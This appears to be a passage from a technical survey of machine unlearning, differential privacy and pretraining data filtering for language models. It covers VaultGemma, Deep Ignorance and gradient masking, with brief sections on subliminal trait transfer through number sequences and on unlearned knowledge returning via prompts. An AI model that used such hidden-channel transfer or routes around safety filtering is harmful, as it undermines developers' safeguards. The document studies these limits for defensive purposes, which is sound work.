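The closure can also leave out facts that a model has learned to infer. No pair of facts or EDU-RELAT-style rule would lead from one noisy distance to Paris, or from the neighbours' health to a diagnosis. The closure may therefore be too small for a model that has learned from thousands of hints, although it is probably too large for questions that a model has to answer instantly.

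### Knowledge that returns in the prompt

The missing information has so far come from the training data, but a user can also supply it in the prompt. If the prompt explains a subject that a model has unlearned, the model can often behave as though it had never unlearned it, because language models are good at using information in their prompts. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. They conclude that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model produces, and that developers will also need to filter content.

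In the family example, removing A and B puts Camila's child outside the closure of what the model retains. But if a user then mentions only that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the model can combine this with Camila's marriage and name Wyatt as her child. Guarding against every such prompt would require computing the closure of the retained facts together with anything a user might say, which nobody can list.

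Not all of this should count as a failure of unlearning. A model that was never trained on the subject could also use an explanation in its prompt, so the result does not show that anything was left in the weights. A user who pastes in a complete explanation also learns nothing new when the model repeats it. The result is more troubling when the user has only part of what they need. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand part of it, or who lacks a single reaction that is harmless by itself. A model that has unlearned the recipe but still has general knowledge of chemistry could help that user.

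Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate a complication specific to filtering. A filter that blocks pictures of him has to recognize him, so it probably learned from pictures of him. The company might remove the concept of Spiderman from its image model and still need it elsewhere in the system.

### Training data with no visible hint

In every case above, a person who read the right documents could see how they bore on the answer, but in the extreme case of subliminal learning, they could not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replied enthusiastically that it was the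 cat.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in a smaller Qwen model. If a preference for cats can pass through a list of numbers, a rule that selects texts by their meaning cannot identify the texts that carry it.

But Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A retrained reference starts from new random weights, so numbers written by the old model should not normally give it the old model's traits. The risk is greater if a company keeps its existing model and trains it further on text from a closely related one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is correct, the effect is even less likely under full retraining. Learning a preference is also much simpler than learning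 how smoke injures a lung.

### Proxies that nobody can list

The hospital had a similar problem with tobacco spending, but it could list its other columns and test how well they predicted smoking. That test works because some patients smoke and others do not. The fact that smoking damages the lungs does not vary across the training data, and nobody has a second collection of texts from a world where smoking is harmless, so there is no obvious way to calculate how much the remaining documents reveal about it.

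Whether a concept can be rebuilt from the remaining text also depends on the model. GPT-4o could make inferences about chatbots that GPT-4o mini could not, so the same D′ may keep a concept out of one model but not another. If a developer deletes just enough text to keep a concept out of the current model, a later model may still infer it from what is left.

The most direct check is to train the reference model on the corrected text and question it, as developers do when they filter a subject out of pretraining data. But unlearning was supposed to avoid this training. A smaller reference model would take less compute, but it might miss inferences that the full-sized model would make.

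## Guarantees for strings, documents and authors

Nobody can list every text that carries a concept, but a developer can list account numbers, documents or the users of a website, and limit what a model learns from each. Most guarantees of this kind come from differential privacy, which covers deleting any one of these units without an unlearning step. The developer has to choose the type of unit before training. A wider unit covers more of what people might want a model to forget, but it usually requires more noise.

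### A marked string

Most of an email is not private. In the sentence "My SSN is 123-45-6789", only the number needs protection, and a model can safely learn the rest. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) defines a guarantee that covers only the sensitive tokens, which are marked by a rule called a policy function. The (ε, δ) inequality must hold for any two datasets that differ only in the marked tokens of one record. If the rule marks digits, training on "My ID is 123" must give nearly the same distribution of models as training on "My ID is 456". The guarantee does not limit what the model learns from "Hello there", because it contains no digits.

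DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise before each weight update. Shi and colleagues use it only for the marked tokens and train normally on the rest. They tested this on Wikipedia articles with every digit marked. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 61 without privacy, 306 with DP-SGD for all tokens and 160 with the selective method. Both private models had an ε of about 4.9, but the selective model's guarantee covers only the digits.

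Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) point out in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that if a rule marks every secret, it is simpler to overwrite the marked strings before training, as the hospital did with its column. This gives an ε of zero without any noise. If the rule misses a secret, the selective method adds no noise for it, so the guarantee fails completely for that secret. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made up ten sentences of the form "My ID is:" followed by six random digits, and inserted each into the training data 20 times. When the rule was imperfect, a model trained with the selective method leaked these numbers about as much as a model with no protection.

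Their own method, confidentially redacted training, uses two rules. The first masks the strings it detects. The second, more cautious rule flags any sentence that might still contain a secret, and the model trains on those sentences with DP-SGD. The method also removes repeated sentences, so that a secret copied word for word counts only once. In the same test, the inserted numbers had an exposure of almost zero.

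The formal guarantee compares a dataset containing a secret with one where a mask replaces it. It therefore protects the content of the secret but not the fact that someone wrote one down. If the cautious rule catches everything that the first rule misses, each secret has at least the full protection of DP-SGD. Zhao and colleagues also prove an average guarantee over all secrets. If the first rule misses a share γ of them, the average guarantee has

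> ε_average = log(1 + γ·(e^ε − 1))

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 0.16 (the paper reports 0.12). This figure is an average over secrets. Nine out of ten are masked and have an ε of zero, while the tenth still has an ε of 1. Any share that the cautious rule also misses is added to δ.

A secret can also leak through the words around it. Dinh and Fioretto (2023), in *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, trained a classifier to recognize sentences that lead up to a secret, such as "My bank security code is". They translated the sentences into ten other languages and back to vary the wording. The classifier then recognized the original sentence every time and variants such as "My new bank security code is" more than 98 per cent of the time. But their theorem requires δ to be larger than the share of sensitive sentences that the classifier misses. If it misses 2 per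 cent, δ must be above 0.02, which is very large for a differential privacy guarantee.

Guarantees for marked strings suit telephone numbers and passwords written in the expected form. A rule that looks for digits will miss Alice's number when she describes it in words, and a distributed concept has no string to mark.

### A fixed-length sequence

A developer can avoid deciding what is sensitive by protecting every piece of text equally. Google did this with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it trained from scratch using DP-SGD and released in September 2025. The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

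An ε of 2 allows any probability to grow by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a particular sequence would answer a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, VaultGemma can do so at most 7.4 per cent of the time. If the first figure is 10 per cent, the limit is 74 per cent, which is little protection for a fact that is easy to guess. The guarantee gives strong protection to a random ten-digit number, because a chance of one in ten billion can rise only to about 8.5 in ten billion.

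The team tested for memorized text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the sample. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences. Earlier Gemma models all had detectable memorization in this test.

The private model is much less capable than a recent model of the same size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
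|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

The largest relative drop is in general knowledge, as expected if the model can hardly learn a fact from a single sequence. Privacy probably does not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma also uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

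The guarantee covers the contents of a single sequence, whose boundaries depend on token count rather than meaning. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled its better sources more often, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times. Each repetition counts as a separate unit, so even a one-page document can occupy seven units, and the stated ε and δ cover only one.

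### Documents and authors

A document-level guarantee covers all the sequences from one document, including repeated ones. An author-level guarantee covers everything one person has written. Both are easy to define when the data come with file names or user accounts, and the developer doesn't have to find the secrets in the text. The resulting model is close to one trained without that document or any of that author's writing.

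Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) use an invented example in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* to show how little this can mean for text. Alice writes to Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce in a separate conversation.

- If we remove Alice's message, Bob's reply still implies the divorce.
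- If we remove the whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie remains.
- If we remove everything Alice has ever written, both of Bob's messages remain.

The data can also contain a person's secrets in text that someone else wrote. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, Brown and colleagues found one in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. An author-level guarantee for the wife would not cover the number, because she did not write the email. Brown and colleagues also mention online networks that warn people about particular individuals, where information about one individual may come from hundreds of other people.

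Author-level protection also has practical limits. In Google's blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that a guarantee for each user would be better where data maps clearly to users. Web text usually can't be matched to users this way, because many pages are anonymous or have several authors, and other people copy them.

### Where a secret ends

Brown and colleagues argue that a guarantee of differential privacy protects a secret only if the chosen unit contains the whole secret. They think it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to determine where a secret begins and ends in text. If Alice's divorce is private, her custody battle probably is too, and so might be a later message that calls her "single". Recognizing the connection requires knowing about Alice and how divorces work. Social changes can also alter which information is secret. The findings of the Panama Papers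 investigation into offshore companies were secret while journalists worked on them and public afterwards, but the source's identity should remain secret.

Enlarging the unit does not solve this, because any number of people may share a secret. More than 300 journalists, for example, discussed the Panama Papers for over a year before publication. Differential privacy gives a group of authors weaker protection as the group grows, on the assumption that widely shared information is less sensitive. Brown and colleagues reject this assumption, since a company credit card number is still secret after a hundred employees have used it.

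Ideally, in their view, a guarantee would cover each secret wherever it occurs. But someone would then have to identify every secret and its boundaries, and differential privacy is attractive because it avoids this task. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public.

Despite their objection, Brown and colleagues accept that the mathematical guarantee holds however the records are related, and that a model trained with differential privacy is better for users than the same model trained without it. It protects a person as well as withholding their own data would have. For some data, such as search history, that may be nearly everything the person wants. The guarantee also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and no memorization test can establish that.

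Many requests also concern a unit directly. If an author wants a company to stop using her blog, an author-level certificate satisfies the request, even if the model still contains most of the information she wrote about. She may have no right to demand more, since the same facts appear in other people's work. In Alice's case, Bob might object to the deletion of his messages. But it would be a mistake to tell Alice that the model no longer contains any information about her divorce.

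The same applies more strongly to a concept. A patient person could perhaps find every message about Alice's divorce, since there might be only a few, but millions of people have written about smoking.

### Facts stated in many sequences

Sinha and McKenna acknowledge the limits of VaultGemma's guarantee. They say that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. The first statement slightly overstates the protection, since an ε of 2 allows the probability of a correct answer to rise sevenfold. The second leaves open how many sequences count as "many".

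A group bound extends the guarantee from one sequence to k sequences by removing them one at a time. Each removal multiplies the permitted probability by e^ε and adds δ, so after k removals the bound is

> P[with all k] ≤ e^(kε) · P[without them] + δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The standard conversion replaces each term in the last bracket with the largest, which gives k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. The table shows the results for VaultGemma.

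| Sequences (k) | Permitted factor, e^(kε) | δ, standard conversion | δ, exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.0000000016 | 0.0000000009 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 26 billion | 4.7 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 196 billion | 38 | 3.4 |

Once δ reaches 1, the inequality holds for every possible model, so it guarantees nothing. This happens at 12 sequences with the standard conversion, and at 13 with the exact sum, which appears in the proof by Zhao and colleagues.

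For an ordinary fact, the bound becomes useless much sooner. If a model trained without the relevant sequences would give the right answer 1 per cent of the time, the bound allows this to rise to 55 per cent when the fact appears in two sequences, and sets no limit when it appears in three. For a random ten-digit number that appears in five sequences, the bound still limits the chance of generating it to about four in a million. A sequence-level guarantee therefore protects a random string far better than an ordinary fact repeated equally often.

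The conversion is pessimistic because it uses only the final ε and δ and ignores how the training worked, so a bound that allows everything does not show that the model leaks anything. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) describes a less pessimistic way to handle groups. Each step of DP-SGD uses a random sample of the data, which usually contains none of the k sequences and occasionally contains one. The method accounts for how many are likely to be present at each step and adds up the effects over the whole of training. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) develops this approach, and Google's library for privacy calculations includes the tools for it.

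VaultGemma's published settings are enough for a rough estimate of the improvement. Training took T = 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each. The data contained 13 trillion tokens, which would make about 12.7 billion sequences, so the chance q that a given sequence is in a given step is about 1 in 24,500. The noise multiplier σ, which is the scale of the noise relative to the largest permitted gradient, was 0.614. Averaging the squared ratio of the two probabilities over all possible outcomes gives this bound:

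> P[with all k] ≤ √(R · P[without them]), where R ≈ exp(T·k²·q²·(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

For 12 sequences, R is about 1.37. The chance of a correct answer could then rise from 1 per cent to at most 12 per cent, whereas the standard conversion set no limit. If the dataset had a third fewer sequences, this limit would be about 14 per cent. The formula leaves out steps that include two or more of the 12 sequences, but these are rare enough to make almost no difference.

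A fact stated in a dozen sequences therefore still has meaningful protection. By about 45 sequences, however, this bound also allows the chance to rise from 1 per cent to certainty. A more exact calculation would raise that number somewhat, but it would not protect a fact that appears in thousands or millions of sequences. Such facts should not be protected, because the model has to learn them to be useful.

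### What private models learn from repetition

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and so were more likely to have been repeated in its training data. Google's own test had sampled the training data evenly, so most of its samples probably occurred only once. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of the Pile passages exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for the two-billion-weight Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent.

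The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check whether or how often each passage occurred there. As with the alphabet and the list of presidents, a model can also complete some text without having seen that exact passage. But VaultGemma also produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, when given the first half. A hash has no pattern to continue, so the model had almost certainly seen this one, probably many times. This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers each occurrence separately.

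Dinh and Fioretto saw a similar effect on a much smaller scale. They repeated a sentence containing a three-digit bank code 450 times in a set of Wikipedia articles. A model trained with DP-SGD usually ranked the real code among the 50 most likely codes. This ranking falls well short of revealing the code, but a model that had learned nothing would usually have ranked it in the hundreds.

Other evidence suggests that private models learn a fact only after much repetition. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. They made 15 passes through the data, with each fact appearing 1 to 60 times per pass. Without private training, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times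 per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total.

A group bound for 60 repetitions at an ε of 13 would be meaningless, yet the model did not learn the fact. The experiment therefore gives a direct example of a useless bound without any visible leak. It had only five facts at each frequency, and the thresholds would not carry over to VaultGemma, which averages its gradients over about half a million sequences per step. (The paper is also inconsistent about the weakest privacy setting it tested, where it gives the required frequency as 30 per pass in one place and 7 in another.)

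Ramesh and colleagues also asked VaultGemma and other models to write Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to split each generated article into claims and check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Subject | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
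| Science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 is a useful comparison because it had the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma, although it has twice as many weights. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen these articles, which all date from after 2020. VaultGemma had very likely trained on the articles but retained little of their detail.

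A model that has not learned a fact may produce a false claim in its place. The private models often did this, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute partly to the noise spreading probability over more of the possible next words. Five computer science students checked articles from a different model, trained further with and without privacy, and also found more unsupported claims in the private version. Someone who wants a model to forget that smoking damages the lungs would not want it to claim that smoking is good for the lungs.

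### How many records a model can unlearn

A company may receive thousands of deletion requests, and a guarantee that covers one record at a time does not determine how many it can grant. Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh introduced deletion capacity in 2021 to measure this limit. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) formally defines it, for a chosen ε and δ, as the largest number of records that a method can unlearn while the model's expected error on new data stays within a fixed margin of the best possible.

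There has to be a limit for methods based on differential privacy, because the noise must conceal all the deleted records at once. Suppose a model consists of d averages, calculated from the records of n patients, and each record has a length of at most 1. One patient can shift the averages by about 1/n, and m patients by about m/n. To hide a shift of that size, every average needs noise of roughly m/(n·ε), and the noise across all d averages has a total length of about √d times as much. If the model can tolerate a total error of g, then

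> m ≤ g·ε·n/√d, approximately

With a million patients, 10,000 averages, ε = 1 and g = 0.1, the company can delete about 1,000 patients. That number doubles with twice as much data and halves with four times as many averages.

The company can handle more deletions if its method uses the deleted records to adjust the model instead of relying on noise alone. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for convex losses, the number of deletions such a method can handle grows with n/d^(1/4) rather than n/√d. With 10,000 weights, that is about ten times as many, ignoring constants. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) cites this advantage as a reason to design methods specifically for unlearning. It also presents a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues that, for some losses, limits how many deletions any certified method can handle, even one with access to all the remaining data. *Tight Bounds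 for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the best known upper and lower limits for methods based on differential privacy.

Another way to raise the capacity is to weaken the guarantee. The standard guarantee must hold even against an attacker who knows all the remaining data. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider such an attacker unrealistic and protect only against one who obtains what the system has stored. A system that learns from a small selection of examples and stores only those has less information to protect and less to update. They give an exact method of this kind for linear classifiers and extend the approach to more general classifiers.

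Large deletions are difficult for both the second-order update and sharding. The theorems about deletion capacity mostly concern convex losses, so they do not give a capacity for a language model.

Deletion capacity is the wrong measure for removing a concept, because it requires the model to remain accurate on new data like the original data, including the kind that was deleted. If one document in a thousand is about smoking, the new data will contain smoking in the same proportion, and removing the concept will make the model less accurate on those documents. A model therefore does best by this measure if it no longer depends on the deleted documents but remains accurate on their subject.

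## Guarantees for whole topics

Someone who asks a company to remove a topic wants the model to get worse at it. None of the guarantees for strings, documents or authors requires this, because each compares the model with one trained without certain texts. A guarantee for a topic has to describe the topic itself, so it needs a substitute for the list of cells used for a table. Researchers have tried a probability distribution, a classifier that selects documents, and a set of weights reserved for the topic.

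### A topic as a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat the texts on a topic as random samples from a distribution p₁, and the texts worth keeping as samples from another distribution, p₂. After some deletions, the remaining data have a distribution p. The deletions succeed if

> KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples x from q. It measures how much worse someone predicts data from q if they expect data from p. The first condition makes the remaining data a poor guide to the topic, and the second keeps them a good guide to everything else. (This ε is a distance between distributions of data, unlike the ε of a certificate.)

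If p₁ and p₂ are bell curves of the same width, the best possible trade-off has an exact form. Write K for KL(p₁‖p₂). For any α of at least K, the smallest achievable ε is

> ε = (√α − √K)²

Suppose the topic is centred at 0 and the rest of the data at 2, both with a variance of 1, so that K = 2. Deleting every sample of the topic leaves p₂, which gives α = 2 and ε = 0. To reach α = 4.5, the centre of the remaining data would have to move to 3, which would raise ε to 0.5. Complete deletion therefore gives α = K, and going further distorts the retained data. If the retained texts closely resemble the topic, K is small, so even complete deletion gives a small α.

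Allouah and colleagues also prove that, as a consequence, the best possible predictor for the edited data has an average log-loss on the topic that exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least α − δ₁. Here δ₁ is the divergence between p₁ and p for the inputs alone, such as the questions in a question-answering dataset.

Subtracting δ₁ can reduce the guarantee to zero. Suppose the topic consists of one question, "Does smoking damage the lungs?", with the answer "yes", and after the deletions this pair makes up one record in a thousand. KL(p₁‖p) is then ln 1000, or about 6.9. Although this distance is large, all of it comes from the question having become rare, so δ₁ is also about 6.9 and the guaranteed increase in loss is zero. Zero is correct because the answer is still "yes" every time the question occurs in the edited data.

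The theorems on how many samples must be deleted cover one-dimensional normal distributions of equal and known width, where the model learns by fitting a single average. With 1,000 samples of each kind, the fitted average starts halfway between the two centres. Deleting 500 random samples of the topic moves it to a third of the way from p₂'s centre to the topic's. The divergence is proportional to the square of the fitted average's distance from p₂'s centre, so KL(p₂‖p) falls from K/4 to K/9.

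Deleting the topic samples farthest from p₂'s centre is more efficient than deleting samples at random. In the researchers' simplified bounds, which ignore constants, random deletion must remove a share 1 − √ε of the topic's samples to achieve a given ε, while selective deletion must remove 1 − ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these shares are 90 and 68 per cent. The advantage is greatest when the two distributions are similar.

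Selective deletion is a sensible way to shift an average, but with text it leaves behind the documents in which a concept is hardest to find. It would remove papers on the pathology of emphysema first, because they are least like ordinary writing, and keep the obituary that mentions forty cigarettes a day.

Allouah and colleagues retrained small classifiers after deleting different shares of an unwanted group. The table shows how much of the group they had to delete to halve the classifier's score on that group.

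| Data | Group to forget | Random deletion | Best selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | comments with any of five swear words | 100% | 85% |
| Text messages | spam | 90% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | cats | 80% | 50% |

Performance on the remaining data changed little over most of the range. For the comments, the classifier still recognized about 88 per cent of the unwanted group until most of it had been removed. A model can evidently learn nearly as much from a fraction of a topic's examples as from all of them, so a method that finds only most of the examples can leave much of what the model learned about the topic. Halving a score also falls far short of removing the topic.

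*Distributional Unlearning* gives no method for identifying which samples belong to a topic. In each experiment, the group was already defined by five keywords, a spam label or an image label. A profane comment without any of the five words counts as a sample of p₂, so the second condition requires the edited data to preserve it. Later work has developed the statistics. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) restates the definition as a hypothesis-testing problem and extends the results for bell curves to higher dimensions and other families of distributions, and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) applies the approach to the representation spaces of language models. But somebody still has to supply samples of "texts from which one can learn that smoking damages the lungs", and choosing them requires the missing rule for deciding which texts qualify.

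### Filtering before training

A classifier can supply an imperfect rule for choosing what to delete. A developer runs it over the training data, deletes whatever it selects and trains a model on the remaining data, D′. This model is itself the retrained reference for D′, so a certificate holds with ε and δ both zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can still learn the topic from D′.

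The most detailed public experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about aspects of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter has two stages:

1. A word list. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on the topic and kept 6,178 of them. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage. About 92 per cent of documents pass without further checks.
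2. A classifier. A smaller language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates how likely each flagged document is to be on the topic.

The "strong" version skips the classifier and deletes every document that the word list flags. This removed 8.4 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main training data and 9.4 per cent of those in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. The "weak" version filters the main data in the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0 per cent of documents. Even when both the word list and the classifier ran on all the data, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

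The researchers tested the models with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of harmless questions related to the topic. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, they gave the model each option separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 per cent in both formats.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
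|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the second format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. That remaining margin may come from knowledge or from test-taking tricks, since the options can contain subtler clues to the answer than the researchers screened for.

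In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to a random baseline, which apparently means that the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its useful abilities did not suffer.

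Documents may be too coarse a unit for filtering, because a page about football can contain a sentence about knee surgery. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens. In one version they did not train the model to predict those tokens, and in another they also replaced them with a placeholder.

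Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After document filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. However, even a seven-thousandth of the computation still amounts to some unfiltered training, and frontier models train for far longer than these did.

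Filtering also seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as writing toxic text. The fact that smoking harms the lungs is knowledge, but it appears in very many ordinary documents. A word list works for virology because the researchers could choose terms that are rare in general text, but there are no such terms for smoking.

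O'Brien and colleagues also tried the textual counterpart of overwriting a column. They had a language model rewrite the research papers with false content and added these versions to the filtered training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the score on the dangerous topic. The researchers suggest that the false papers taught the trained model enough biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

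A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues asked a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, based on the abstracts of biology papers, that an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer after reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this. As with "ununlearning", the result does not mean that the filter failed.

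### How many documents a filter misses

The filter's recall, the share of a topic's documents that it finds, determines how complete the deletion is. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98.2 per cent. Its precision was 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were off topic.

This recall does not show how many relevant web pages the word list missed, although the main training data consisted entirely of web pages. Most of the test documents on the topic were research papers or versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The other 1,027 were web pages drawn from those the list had already flagged, so it was very unlikely to miss them. The published figures are consistent with this. Recall was 98.0 per cent on the 9,782 papers and rewritten versions, and adding 1,027 pages with no misses gives 98.2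 per cent.

If 1,000,000 documents cover a topic, a filter with a recall of 99 per cent leaves 10,000 of them, and one with a recall of 98.2 per cent leaves 18,000. For VaultGemma, even the tighter group bound stopped limiting what the model could learn about an ordinary fact at about 45 sequences. To leave only 45 documents, a filter would need a recall of 99.9955 per cent.

It would be very hard to establish that a filter is this good. If it finds all of 300 randomly chosen documents on the topic, we can be 95 per cent confident that its recall is at least 99 per cent. To establish a recall of 99.9955 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to find all of about 67,000 such documents, which would have to be collected without its help. If one document in a thousand is on the topic, collecting them would mean checking about 67 million documents. A language model could do the checking,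 but the documents it missed would then limit the recall that could be established.

Developers can accept lower precision to get higher recall. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if it selects more text and the model trains for long enough. For smoking, selecting more text would mean deleting novels, obituaries and insurance documents that are useful for other reasons.

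It is unclear whether missed documents matter more or less as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective, because larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, expect larger models to need more accurate filters, citing evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Both could be right, since a model could fall behind on medicine as a whole and still learn a particular fact that a few hundred missed documents repeat.

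### Weights reserved for a topic

In the third approach, developers train the model on the topic but try to control where it stores the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general method, which masks gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a network. After training, developers can delete the part that holds the topic.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of their larger model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for the topic. Training then depends on a text's label:

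| Text | While the model reads it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as on the topic | all weights active | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other | reserved weights switched off | ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | all weights active | all weights |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

If every text had a label, this would amount to filtering. Texts on the topic would never update the ordinary weights, and the reserved weights would be off while other texts updated the ordinary ones. Apart from details of the optimizer, the ordinary weights would end up as if the data had never included the topic. Unlabelled text breaks this equivalence, even when none of it is on the topic, because the reserved weights are active while it updates the ordinary ones. What the reserved weights have learned can then affect the ordinary weights indirectly, and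 no theorem bounds this effect.

Unlabelled text is also the reason to use the method. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, they respond most strongly to texts on the topic, so unlabelled texts on the topic mainly update those weights too. A document that a filter misses has its full effect on the model, whereas with this method much of that effect is on the reserved weights.

To measure the effect, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run, they left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 0.7 per cent had leaked. For the largest model in this experiment, with 64 million weights, leakage was between 0.5 and 2 per cent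 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher for smaller models.

If the same rates held for the corpus above, the 10,000 missed documents would have the effect of only 50 to 200 documents. That is probably too optimistic for most topics. Spanish and English share few words, so the network can easily separate them, while texts about smoking share nearly all their words with other texts.

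A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter deleted articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology, and the strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers expressed each loss of ability as a share of training computation, so a 40 per cent loss means the model does only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 60 per cent of the computation. The loss on biology was 95 to 96 per cent for the filters and 99 per cent for selective masking.

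| Method | Loss on related sciences | Loss on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains, because the filtered models spent more of their training on general articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and damaged neighbouring subjects less, though still far more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because their models are far smaller than frontier systems and they measured only how well the models predict text.

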